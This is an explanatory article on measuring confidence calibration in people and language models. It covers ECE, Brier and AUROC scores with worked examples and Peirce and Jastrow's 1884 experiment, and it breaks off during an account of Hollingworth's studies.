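# Testing whether stated confidence tracks accuracy in people and language models

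## What the test compares and how it is scored

Confidence calibration is how closely the stated confidence of a subject, either a person or a computer program, matches how often its answers are right. Psychologists, meteorologists and AI researchers all measure it with much the same test. The subject answers many questions and states how likely each answer is to be right. The experimenter checks the answers against a key, groups them by stated confidence and calculates what share of each group is right. The subject is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence are right, and the other confidence levels match in the same way.

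Peirce and Jastrow ran an early version of the test in 1884, using graded marks of confidence in an experiment on the sense of pressure. Later psychologists replaced the marks with percentages. In the 2020s, researchers applied the test to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can also write a percentage next to an answer.

A subject's stated confidence is whatever it reports, whether a mark, a word or a number. When stated confidence doesn't match accuracy, there are at least two possible reasons. The subject may be mistaken about how reliable it is, or it may have a decent sense of which answers are more likely to be right but attach the wrong numbers to them. The usual scores respond differently to these two faults, so it is easy to misread an experiment without knowing which faults each score reflects.

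### Why one answer is never enough

Calibration is a property of a collection of reports, not of a single report. If someone gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and it turns out false, they may still be well calibrated, because a 70% claim leaves room for being wrong three times in ten. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, contrast this with a judge who assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements of which only 25 are true. That judge is poorly calibrated. The statistician Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defines calibration over a conceptually infinite run of forecasts, and notes that this avoids having to decide what the "true" probability of rain was on any particular day.

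The basic way to display the results is a calibration curve. To draw one, the experimenter collects many answers with known outcomes, groups them by stated confidence (60% to 69%, say), and computes the share of correct answers in each group. The curve plots that share on the vertical axis against the group's average confidence on the horizontal axis. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

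The lowest confidence a subject can sensibly report depends on the form of the question. Lichtenstein and colleagues use absinthe as an example. If asked openly what absinthe is, a subject can sensibly report anything from 0 to 100%. If asked whether it is a precious stone or a liqueur, a subject who picks the option they think likelier should never report less than 50%, because guessing would be right half the time. With four options, the minimum is 25%. A report of 50% can therefore mean a guess when there are two options but some knowledge when there are four.

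### One hundred answers and four scores

Suppose a subject gives 100 answers, 50 with a stated confidence of 90% and 50 with a stated confidence of 60%. The subject gets 40 of the 90% answers and 30 of the 60% answers right. The calibration curve then has two points. The point for the 60% answers is on the diagonal, because 60% of them are right, and the point for the 90% answers is below it, because only 80% of them are right.

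In the formulas, N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and yᵢ is the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

**Overconfidence** is mean confidence minus the share right:

overconfidence = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ = 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05

The sign is useful, since a negative value means underconfidence. The weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** takes the gap in each group without its sign, and weights it by the size of the group. With n_b answers in group b:

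ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in b − mean confidence in b|

ECE = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.05

The name comes from machine learning, but the formula is older. Lichtenstein and colleagues credit it to the psychologists Adams and Adams, who called it "mean absolute discrepancy" in 1961. Its value matches the overconfidence figure here only because one group is miscalibrated and the other is not.

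**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 20.5, or 0.205 per answer. Brier (1950) introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. Brier added the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so the original score runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern one.

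**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a name from radar work that nobody needs to remember) ignores the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a right answer drawn at random carries higher confidence than a wrong answer drawn at random, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(right answer higher) + ½ Pr(tie)

Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. In 800 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one has 60%. In another 1,000, both answers have the same confidence, so each pair counts as half. The score is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

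The subject's confidence reports can change while its answers stay the same. It could report 70% for every answer, or keep its two levels but report 80% where it used to report 90%.

| Reports on the same 100 answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on fifty, 60% on fifty | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 70% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 80% on fifty, 60% on fifty | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |

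The subject who reports 70% throughout is perfectly calibrated and no help at all to anyone who wants to know which answers to double-check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use the same case to separate calibration from knowing which individual answers are right. Meteorologists have sometimes called this a "no skill" forecast, although the psychologist Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, objects that it takes some knowledge to pick the right constant. (A layperson would struggle to guess how many personal loans default. A banker would not.)

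What the constant report lacks is resolution: the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into a calibration part, a resolution part, and a part that depends only on how many answers were right:

Brier = Σ (n_b / N)(mean confidence in b − share right in b)² − Σ (n_b / N)(share right in b − overall share right)² + (overall share right)(1 − overall share right)

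The split is exact when all the reports in a group are identical, as they are here. For the original reports it comes to

0.205 = 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210

The first number is the penalty for stating 90% confidence in answers that were right 80% of the time. The second is the credit for separating a group of answers that was right 80% of the time from one that was right 60% of the time. Stating 70% for every answer would remove both, and because the credit was twice the penalty, the subject's score would get worse. Changing the 90% statements to 80% would remove the penalty and keep the credit.

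The same trade-off appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. One signal was the agreement among a model's answers when it answered the same question repeatedly. Another was the confidence the model wrote down, corrected for calibration. The agreement signal had the worse ECE, but about twice the resolution of written confidence and the best Brier score in the comparison. Written confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the overall success rate, and in nine of the ten test conditions it never rose above 50%. Someone choosing between the two by ECE alone would have picked the less informative one. Yates warned in 1982 that research emphasized calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities.

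The third part of the split can also make comparisons of Brier scores misleading. Yates imagines two doctors predicting which patients have a disease. The first scores 0.13 and the second 0.23, so the first looks much better. But if 10% of the first doctor's patients have the disease, against 45% of the second's, the third part alone is 0.09 for the first doctor and 0.2475 for the second. Subtracting it from each score shows that the second doctor has the greater skill.

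*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored fifteen language models on 200 four-option questions and treated a lower Brier score as better calibration, but the score also depends on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied with another model for the lowest score, 0.103, and was the most accurate of the fifteen, at 82.7%. A subject with that accuracy who stated 82.7% confidence in every answer would score 0.143 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so a fair part of the model's good score comes from its accuracy. The worst score, 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is easier to interpret. The third part of the Brier score can never exceed 0.25, so that model must have a large calibration error, at least 0.117.

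### Why the best report is the true belief

Brier's worry was that forecasters would play the system. Under a badly chosen score, a forecaster can do better by announcing something other than what he expects. The Brier score removes the temptation, and the proof takes one line. Suppose a subject believes its answer has probability q of being right, and reports p. The score it expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

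The subject cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting the actual belief gives the best expected score. If the belief is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90%, and 0.30 for 100%.

Other scores that look just as sensible can reward overstated confidence. If the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of the squared difference, a subject who is 70% confident expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it does best to claim certainty.

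The Brier score is what statisticians call a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats the score as a reward and calls a rule strictly proper if forecasters have a higher expected reward from announcing the probabilities they believe than from announcing any others. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper. ECE is not, because a subject can bring its ECE to zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time, whatever it believes about the individual answers, as the second row of the table shows.

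This result applies only when the subject is trying to get a good score, because of payment, instructions or (for a model) training. Calculating a Brier score afterwards does not make the answers sincere if the subject had no stake in the score. The rule also draws out what the subject believes, which may be false. A subject that sincerely expects 90% of a group of answers to be right, when 80% are, should still report 90%, and its Brier score will be worse by an average of 0.01 per answer than if it had reported 80%.

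### How far to trust an ECE

ECE is the most common calibration score for machine learning systems, but it depends on how the scorer groups answers by confidence, which has nothing to do with the person or model being tested. If 35 of the 60% answers in the example were right instead of 30, confidence would differ from accuracy by ten points in each group, in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 0.10. If the same answers were all put in one group running from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be 0.

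In practice the differences are smaller, though still large enough to matter when two systems are close. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.133 with five groups and 0.156 with twenty for the same set of confidences, although the ranking of the three methods compared stayed the same throughout. Language models add a complication because they use very few distinct numbers. When GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answered exam questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 100, its ratings clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) shows that moving from ten groups to twenty could then change the ECE by up to about 13%, because a small shift in a boundary can move many answers into a different group.

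Sample size matters at least as much. If a perfectly calibrated subject gives ten answers at 70% confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 1 point. ECE adds the sizes of these differences and ignores their direction, so they accumulate instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated subject gets a positive score. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) showed this by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 answers in 15 groups of equal width, the ECE was systematically well above zero. The bias was smaller when each group held the same number of answers. Using more groups doesn't remove the bias, because each group then holds fewer answers. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves, for a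 squared version of the measure, that the bias becomes negligible only if the number of groups stays small relative to the number of answers.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the size of the effect on a language task. Random subsets of 50 items from one dataset had an average ECE of 0.263, and subsets of 500 had 0.240. The standard deviation across subsets fell more, from 0.038 to 0.008, though some of that drop is automatic because subsets of 500 from a dataset of only 771 items share many of the same items. The 100-answer example is also small. A subject whose answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time in the long run would still get 40 or fewer out of 50 right about once in forty tries.

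### Three readings of a language model's confidence

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. After this initial training, developers train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions. Very little of the published testing of these systems covers calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration score.

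A person in one of these experiments gives one report per answer. With a model, an experimenter has at least three places to look.

- **Verbalised confidence** is the number or phrase the model writes when a prompt asks for it. A typical prompt, which Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, borrow from earlier work, asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct. This works on any model, and it is the only one of the three that an ordinary user is likely to see.
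- **Token probability** comes from the model's output layer. An answer usually takes several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would penalise long answers, so Kim and Kang take the geometric mean.
- **Agreement among repeated answers** requires running the model on the same question many times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If 15 runs out of 20 end in "liqueur", the confidence in "liqueur" is 75%.

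None of these is automatically a probability of being right. Token probability measures how likely a string of words is at a given point in a text, which depends heavily on the preceding text. Kim and Kang held the answers of five models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers by score also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Agreement can also mislead, because a model that makes the same mistake on every run receives the highest possible confidence score.

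Different readings of a model's confidence can also give different calibration results. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) finds an ECE of 0.561 for verbalised confidence and 0.429 for token probability on exam questions in African languages, while the two are about equal in English. A claim that a model is badly calibrated is therefore incomplete without the reading used. The labels for these readings can also vary in meaning between papers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" for the probabilities of the digits in the model's written confidence, and "self-consistency" for the average written confidence among the runs that gave the most common answer, so both measures depend partly on verbalised confidence.

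### The private scale

A subject presumably has some sense of which answers are safer before it writes "90%". The private scale is this inner ordering, from least sure to most sure, before the subject turns it into a mark, a word or a percentage. For a person it might be a feeling, and for a model it would be some quantity inside the computation. The ordering need not be in units of probability. *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) describes how many early psychologists asked for grades instead, such as a, b, c and d, running from certain to guess. A "b" can be informative, but it doesn't state a probability that could be checked against accuracy.

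Brier's paper contains a good example of an ordering with the wrong numbers on it. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained after 7% of the forecasts in the lowest class (0 to 19%) and after only 50% of those in the highest (80 to 100%), with the classes in between rising in order. Brier's advice was that the forecaster should "adjust his scale". Yates takes the idea to an absurd extreme with a stock analyst who forecasts an even number of tenths whenever the market is going to rise and an odd number whenever it is not. Resolution in Murphy's sense is perfect, and the forecasts are worthless until somebody works out the code. (AUROC would miss this one, because it assumes that a higher number means more confidence.)

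If only the stated numbers are wrong, the listener can correct them. Dawid mentions a common suggestion that when it has rained on 20% of the days for which a forecaster said 30%, the listener should read the forecaster's next 30% as 20%. This is called recalibration. Testing it fairly means working out the new labels from one set of answers and trying them on another. In the 100-answer example, recalibration would change 90% to 80%, as in the third row of the table.

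Successful recalibration shows that the ordering carried information, but not what the subject meant by the old number. Suppose two people both produce the 100 answers above. One expects nine out of ten of the 90% answers to be right and would willingly stake $8 to win $1 on each of them, steadily losing money. The other knows that only four in five of these answers are right and would refuse the bet, but writes "90%" for answers they feel good about. Their calibration curves and all four scores are identical, so telling them apart takes a different experiment, such as offering the bet or changing the scale.

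## Peirce and Jastrow's pressure experiment of 1884

Charles Sanders Peirce, a philosopher who lectured on logic at Johns Hopkins University, and Joseph Jastrow, a doctoral student there, began testing each other's sense of pressure in December 1883 and continued into the spring. They measured confidence to help them argue against a theory of sensation. But they recorded a confidence rating with every answer and printed the counts, so readers can still compare the ratings with the accuracy of the answers. They presented the results in October 1884 and published them the next year in *On Small Differences in Sensation*.

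### The dispute over a least perceptible difference

Gustav Fechner, the German founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli), held that there is a least perceptible difference between two stimuli. In his view, if two pressures differ by less than a certain ratio, nobody can feel which is greater, and someone forced to choose should be right half the time.

Peirce and Jastrow thought that many small accidents disturb an impression on its way from the skin to the brain, so the difference a person feels is the real difference plus a random error. Astronomers already treated measurement errors this way. On this theory, even when the real difference is very small, the person will be right slightly more than half the time, by a predictable amount.

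Peirce and Jastrow based the prediction for each person on one number, the size that half of that person's errors stay below. For Peirce, this was 5.1% of the pressure. The theory then predicts that he would give 21.0 wrong answers in every fifty when the pressures differ by 1.5%, 17.2 at 3%, and 10.7 at 6%. He averaged 21.6, 19.3 and 10.4. Someone guessing would average 25 at every difference, and would do at least as well as Peirce did in his 250 trials at 1.5% about 2% of the time. Jastrow's results, from more than three times as many trials, also followed the predicted curve.

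Confidence became part of the experiment because of how Fechner had worked. According to *From Postal Scale to Psychological Apparatus* (Cristalli and Jackson, 2023), Fechner lifted weights he had prepared himself and trusted himself to say in good faith whether he felt a difference. If people choose correctly more than half the time when they feel no difference, their reports of feeling none are not evidence for a threshold.

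### The scale, the cards and the four marks

The apparatus was an adapted post-office scale. The subject rested a fingertip against a small plate at the end of the beam, and a kilogram in the pan pressed the plate against the finger with a quarter of its weight. A rubber cap on the plate kept the finger from feeling cold metal. To change the pressure, the operator lowered a smaller pan of weights onto the first one, or lifted it off, using a rubber thread to prevent jolts. Fifteen grams in the small pan changed the pressure by 1.5%, and sixty grams by 6%. A screen hid the operator's movements.

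In each trial, the operator either added the extra weight and then took it off, or started with it on, took it off and put it back. The subject called "change" when he was ready for each change, then said which order he had felt and rated his confidence.

A shuffled pack of 25 playing cards, 12 red and 13 black or the reverse, set the order of the changes. The operator followed the colour of the next card, so the subject couldn't benefit from guessing the operator's habits. The operator also recorded the results with the cards, laying each one face down for a right answer or face up for a wrong one, and turning it so that the holes punched in one corner showed the mark. Each man did 150 trials in a two-hour sitting, in blocks of 25 with the same weight. Cristalli and Jackson call this the first experiment to use both blinding and randomisation thoroughly.

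Peirce and Jastrow defined the marks as follows:

- **0** was the "absence of any preference for one answer over its opposite", so that answering at all seemed nonsensical.
- **1** was "a distinct leaning to one alternative".
- **2** was "some little confidence of being right".
- **3** was "as strong a confidence as one would have about such sensations".

They added that a 0 meant the subject had noticed no preference while attending to his feelings as closely as he conveniently could, so a trace of preference might still have been present.

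The subject had to choose even after giving a confidence rating of 0. According to *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), some contemporaries objected because psychologists then valued introspection highly, and it seemed pointless to demand an answer from someone who had just reported having none. But without the forced guess, the experimenters could not have compared the 0 ratings with the subject's accuracy.

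Peirce returned to the experiment about 25 years later, in reflections that appear in *Science and Philosophy*, a volume of his collected papers. He recalled that the subject never received any hint of whether an answer was right, so neither man could learn during the trials how well his marks matched his accuracy. He also remembered the subject giving the mark before the answer, whereas the original paper mentions the answer first. The order could matter a little, because a subject who gives the mark first is judging whether he can tell, rather than how sure he is of a particular answer.

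### What each mark was worth

There are three sets of counts, one for Peirce and two for Jastrow, who moved to smaller weights partway through.

| Mark | Peirce, 1,125 trials | Jastrow, 1,975 trials (15, 30 and 60 g) | Jastrow, 1,675 trials (5, 10 and 20 g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 wrong of 706 (38%) | 340 wrong of 1,123 (30%) | 522 wrong of 1,560 (33%) |
| 1 | 51 wrong of 282 (18%) | 97 wrong of 594 (16%) | 16 wrong of 115 (14%) |
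| 2 | 10 wrong of 102 (10%) | 12 wrong of 196 (6%) | none given |
| 3 | 1 wrong of 35 (3%) | 2 wrong of 62 (3%) | none given |

The paper gives the number of 1s in Jastrow's first series as 594 in one place and 504 in another. The counts for the four marks add up to 1,975 only with 594, so 504 is a misprint.

In every column, higher marks go with fewer errors. Since the marks aren't probabilities, AUROC is the score to use. Peirce gave 793 right answers and 332 wrong ones, which makes 263,276 pairs. The right answer has the higher mark in 103,156 of them, and the two marks are equal in 130,455. Counting ties as half,

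AUROC = (103,156 + 65,227.5) / 263,276 ≈ 0.64

That is much better than nothing, but not impressive by itself. Peirce gave 63% of his answers a mark of 0, so almost half the pairs are ties. His higher marks were quite informative.

The same calculation gives 0.63 for Jastrow's first series and 0.53 for his second. The figure fell because Jastrow had almost stopped using the mark of 1, although answers with that mark were still right 86% of the time.

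### The formula and the index of confidence

Peirce and Jastrow reported that the average marks seemed to fit a formula:

m = c log(p / (1 − p))

Here m is the average mark, p is the probability of a right answer, and c is a constant they named the "index of confidence". The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of being right. The odds are 1 at even chances and 10 when there are ten right answers for every wrong one, so the base-10 log odds are 0 and 1 respectively.

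Peirce had already proposed the logarithm of the odds as a "thermometer" for how strongly a person ought to believe something, in *The Probability of Induction* (1878). *A defense of Columbo* (2010) explains that the logarithm is attractive because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects add on a logarithmic scale. The 1884 formula is instead a claim about the marks people actually give.

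The reprint in *Science and Philosophy* includes the comparison for Peirce:

| Difference in pressure | Wrong answers in fifty | Average mark observed | Average mark from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 8% | 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 6% | 10.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 13 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4% | 15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3% | 19.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.5% | 21.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The fit is good where there is plenty of data. The rows for 10%, 8%, 5% and 4% come from a single set of fifty trials each, and those are the rows where the formula misses. (Peirce's 1,125 trials seem to include these sets, although the paper describes them as trials with 15, 30 and 60 grams. The daily results reach 1,100 trials and 331 errors only if the other weights count too.)

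Still, this is weak support for a logarithm in particular, because log odds rise almost linearly with accuracy between about 55% and 80%. A rule that made the average mark proportional to how far accuracy exceeds 50% would fit every row but the top one about as well.

The formula's last column implies a c of about 1.25, which means that a tenfold increase in the odds of being right raises the average mark by about 1.25. Another subject with the same accuracy but a c of 2.5 would give marks twice as high on average. His higher marks wouldn't mean that he knew more than Peirce about the pressures, or necessarily about his own reliability. So c describes how high a person's marks are at a given level of accuracy, and someone who doesn't know a person's c can't convert that person's marks into probabilities.

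The formula describes the average mark for trials with the same weight difference, not the accuracy of answers with a given mark. Solving it for p at marks of 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives 50%, 86%, 98% and 99.6%, whereas Peirce's answers with those marks were right 62%, 82%, 90% and 97% of the time. This mismatch doesn't show that the formula is wrong, because trials with the same weight difference received a mixture of marks. At the 3% difference, where the average was 0.3, at least seven in ten marks must have been 0s, and the rest were higher. Answers marked 0 also came from a mixture of weight differences, including some that were easy to judge.

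To see how far apart the marks were in practice, the accuracy at each mark can go on the same logarithmic scale:

| Mark | Peirce | Jastrow, larger weights | Jastrow, smaller weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.19 | – |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.48 | – |

From each confidence mark to the next, Peirce's log odds of being right rise by 0.45, 0.31 and 0.57, and those in Jastrow's first series rise by 0.35, 0.48 and 0.29. These steps are roughly even, whereas in percentages Peirce's first step is 20 points and the next two are 8 and 7. Each extra mark multiplied the odds of being right by somewhere between two and four. Both men were right more than half the time even at their lowest mark, so the scale starts above a log odds of 0.

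### What a mark of 0 meant

Peirce and Jastrow wrote that subjects marked their confidence as 0 in cases where they were right three times out of five. That matches Peirce's own series, at 62%. Jastrow did better, with 70% in his first series and 67% in his second, and over all three series the figure is two in three. Luck can't explain it: a coin would get about 353 of Peirce's 706 answers right, give or take 13 or so, and he got 436. (Writing from memory decades later, Peirce thought there had been nearly a thousand 0s. There were 3,389.)

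If a 0 meant "my chance of being right is 50%", then both men underestimated their accuracy. Peirce later wrote that the subject thought he was giving these answers quite at random, which suggests that he really did misjudge his own reliability. Peirce's explanation was that straining to feel a difference got in the way, and that the guess came more easily once the subject had given up.

Alternatively, 0 may have covered everything from no feeling at all to a feeling too slight for a 1, because it was the lowest mark available. The original paper's caveat about 0 suggests this reading. Later critics of such experiments made a similar objection. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) traces it to the psychologist Eriksen, who argued that reports of not perceiving something may reflect a person's threshold for reporting it.

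Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, avoided this problem by having observers compare their confidence in two judgements instead of rating it. On each trial, nine observers made two judgements about the tilt of a faint striped patch, but for one of them no patch was shown. They then picked the judgement they felt surer of. As soon as observers could judge the real patch better than chance, they also picked that judgement more often. Peirce and Jastrow never ran a trial without a change in pressure, so we can't tell whether the guesses they rated 0 would have felt any different from guesses made when the pressure hadn't changed.

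Careless marking would also push accuracy on the trials marked 0 above chance. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, names Peirce and Jastrow among the early users of a method that measures performance only on trials with no reported awareness. If reports contain random errors, some trials on which the subject did feel something will be classed as "unaware" and raise the accuracy for that group. Shanks simulated a model with no unconscious perception, and this method produced results that appeared to show it.

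We can calculate from Peirce's data how much carelessness this would take. Suppose his true guesses were right 50% of the time, and the rest of his 0s were answers he should have marked 1, which were right 82% of the time. Then about 37% of the 0s, some 260 answers, would have to be misplaced, nearly as many as the 282 he did mark as 1. That seems like a lot for someone paying close attention to his own feelings, so a broad bottom category probably explains more of the result than carelessness does. The experiment did not test whether Peirce would have turned down a bet at slightly better than even odds on one of his 0s.

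### Jastrow's marks after the change of weights

When Jastrow switched from weights of 15, 30 and 60 grams to weights of 5, 10 and 20 grams, the share of 0s among his marks rose from 57% to 93%, and the 2s and 3s, which had made up 13%, disappeared. This change is better evidence that the marks belonged to a private scale.

Some fall in confidence was reasonable, since the new trials were harder and his error rate rose from 23% to 32%. But Peirce and Jastrow report that his judgement had decidedly improved by then, which presumably means he did better than before at differences of a given size. His marks also fell much further than the rise in errors can explain. Pooling the trials in each series gives a rough c of 1.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. If c had stayed at 1.1, his average mark would have fallen from 0.59 to about 0.36, but it fell to 0.07.

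Peirce and Jastrow guessed that Jastrow's confidence fell because he no longer had the feeling of a 60-gram difference fresh in his memory. The drop is slightly surprising. If he had been spreading the four marks over whatever range of sensations he was getting, removing the strongest sensations should have raised his marks for the others. Perhaps feeling the heavy weight had reminded him what a difference felt like, and without it he trusted the fainter sensations less. The paper reports no return to the 60-gram weight to see if his confidence came back, and he had also had more practice by then.

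Meanwhile, the accuracy of each mark changed little. Answers marked 0 went from 70% right to 67%, and answers marked 1 went from 84% to 86%. Recalibrating Jastrow's marks on the first series would have given accuracy estimates for the second that were off by only two or three points, but using the first series to predict his confidence at a given accuracy would have given badly wrong results.

The stability may have been partly luck, because Peirce and Jastrow also found that answers with the same mark were right more often when the weight difference was larger. Moving to smaller weights should therefore have made each mark less reliable, but Jastrow seems to have offset this by becoming both stricter about giving each mark and better at the task.

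The link between weight and reliability is some evidence of what the marks were measuring. Even a perfectly calibrated subject would show it if he couldn't tell easy trials from hard ones, because his "80%" would be an average over both. But these subjects had helped design the schedule, and the weights came in blocks of 25 in a regular order, so they could normally have known which weight was in use. A subject who wanted a 1 to mean the same chance of being right throughout could have given fewer 1s in the light blocks. Apparently neither man adjusted enough for this. That fits Peirce and Jastrow's view that confidence was probably a separate sensation, a feeling of the difference between two pressures. Such a feeling can be a good guide to accuracy even if the subject isn't estimating his chance of being right.

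### Two subjects who were also the experimenters

Peirce and Jastrow were the two subjects in their own experiment, and both wanted to disprove Fechner's threshold. Six years earlier, Peirce had also published a theory of belief that used the same logarithm that his confidence marks later fit. The screen and the shuffled cards prevented him from faking correct answers, but no similar safeguard kept his expectations from influencing the marks.

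The two men gave the highest confidence mark, 3, in only 97 of 4,775 trials, and made three errors in those 97. If Peirce had made one more error in the 35 trials he marked 3, his log odds for that mark would have fallen from 1.53 to 1.22, and the steps between marks would look less even.

The procedure also had problems. Peirce's dated trials all fall in December and January, before the two men had finished improving it. The operator was still removing the weight by pressing the beam with his finger, and the mechanical device that replaced this gave more uniform results. In the later trials, the subject began unconsciously counting the changes of each kind in a set. Since every set had 12 of one kind and 13 of the other, the count could have helped him guess towards the end. That might have raised the accuracy of Jastrow's 0s a little, regardless of what he felt with his finger.

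### The re-enactment

Cristalli and Jackson rebuilt the apparatus from a 1912 postal scale and a drawing in an 1890s psychology textbook. After much practice, they recorded 300 trials each, using the original weights of 15, 30 and 60 grams. They lightly modernised the descriptions of the confidence marks, describing 0, for example, as a feeling of merely guessing.

The subjects' accuracy rose gradually with the weight, without the sudden jump that a threshold would produce. At each weight, they were right more often when they gave higher confidence marks, and even the answers they marked 0 were right well above chance. Two answers marked 3 were wrong. Under Peirce and Jastrow's theory, such mistakes are bound to happen occasionally, because a large random error can make a subject clearly feel a change in the wrong direction.

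The re-enactment shares the main weakness of the original, since the two authors were again the only subjects and had sketched the results they expected beforehand. They ran 200 trials at each weight but didn't test whether their score at the smallest difference could have been due to chance. They also used the same three weights throughout, so they didn't repeat the change that had made Jastrow's confidence collapse.

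## Graded marks across many tasks, 1892 to 1923

Peirce and Jastrow tested one sensation in two subjects. Later psychologists who used graded marks studied more observers and, by the 1920s, tasks as different as spelling and geography. Higher marks still usually went with more right answers, but accuracy at a given mark depended heavily on the person and the task.

### What "quite confident" meant to different observers

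Cattell and Fullerton's *The Psychophysics of Movement* summarises three years of experiments on arm movements, lifted weights and lights, with more than 20,000 judgements. In one type of trial, the observer compared two nearly equal stimuli and had to say which was greater, without the option of answering "doubtful". The observer could separately add a mark for "quite confident", "fairly confident" or "less confident".

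For any one observer, the marks were a fair guide to accuracy, but among the nine people who judged weights and the nine who judged lights, the more confident were not better at telling fine differences apart. The full monograph of 1892 goes further, reporting that the observers who felt most confident about weights needed the largest differences to be right three times in four (quoted in Hollingworth's *Experimental Studies in Judgment*, 1913). Cattell and Fullerton concluded that people attach very different meanings to the same degree of confidence.

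They also saw that accuracy doesn't measure how strong a feeling of confidence is. An observer might always be right when "quite confident" and right 97% of the time when "fairly confident", but that wouldn't mean the strengths of the two feelings were in the ratio of 100 to 97.

In Griffing's (1895) experiments with pressure and impact on the skin, the share of confident judgements that were wrong ranged from one in fifty for some observers to one in three for others. Hollingworth quotes Griffing as finding no relation between these shares and how finely the observers could discriminate, so a keener sense of touch doesn't explain the differences. The observers' guesses were right 59% of the time on average, so Peirce and Jastrow were not unusual in guessing better than chance.

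Henmon (1911) asked people which of two lines was longer and timed their answers. Each subject made 500 judgements, and some were "perfectly confident" in 90% of them, others in fewer than 10%. According to Trow's *The Psychology of Confidence* (1923), Henmon's subjects were right 91%, 75%, 59% and 41% of the time at the four degrees of confidence, from highest to lowest. The last figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. Henmon's lowest mark was "doubtful", and perhaps some subjects used it when they suspected they had just answered wrongly, rather than when they had no idea.

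Henmon's timings suggest that the marks reflected something already happening while the subject decided, since answers took longer as confidence fell. Wrong answers were slower than right ones on average, but among answers with the same mark, the wrong ones were generally quicker. Wrong answers were slower overall because they were concentrated in the low-confidence groups, where all answers were slow.

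### Hollingworth's judgements of performance

Hollingworth extended the method from judgments of sensations to people's judgments of their own performance. In his first experiment, three people, including himself, did three tasks as fast as they could: tapping a metal plate 400 times, naming 100 patches of colour, and giving the opposites of 50 adjectives. They did 60 practice rounds of each task, then 72 more. After each of those 72, without seeing their time, they judged whether they had been faster or slower than usual (the median of the previous seven rounds) and marked their confidence from A ("absolutely certain") to D ("a mere guess").

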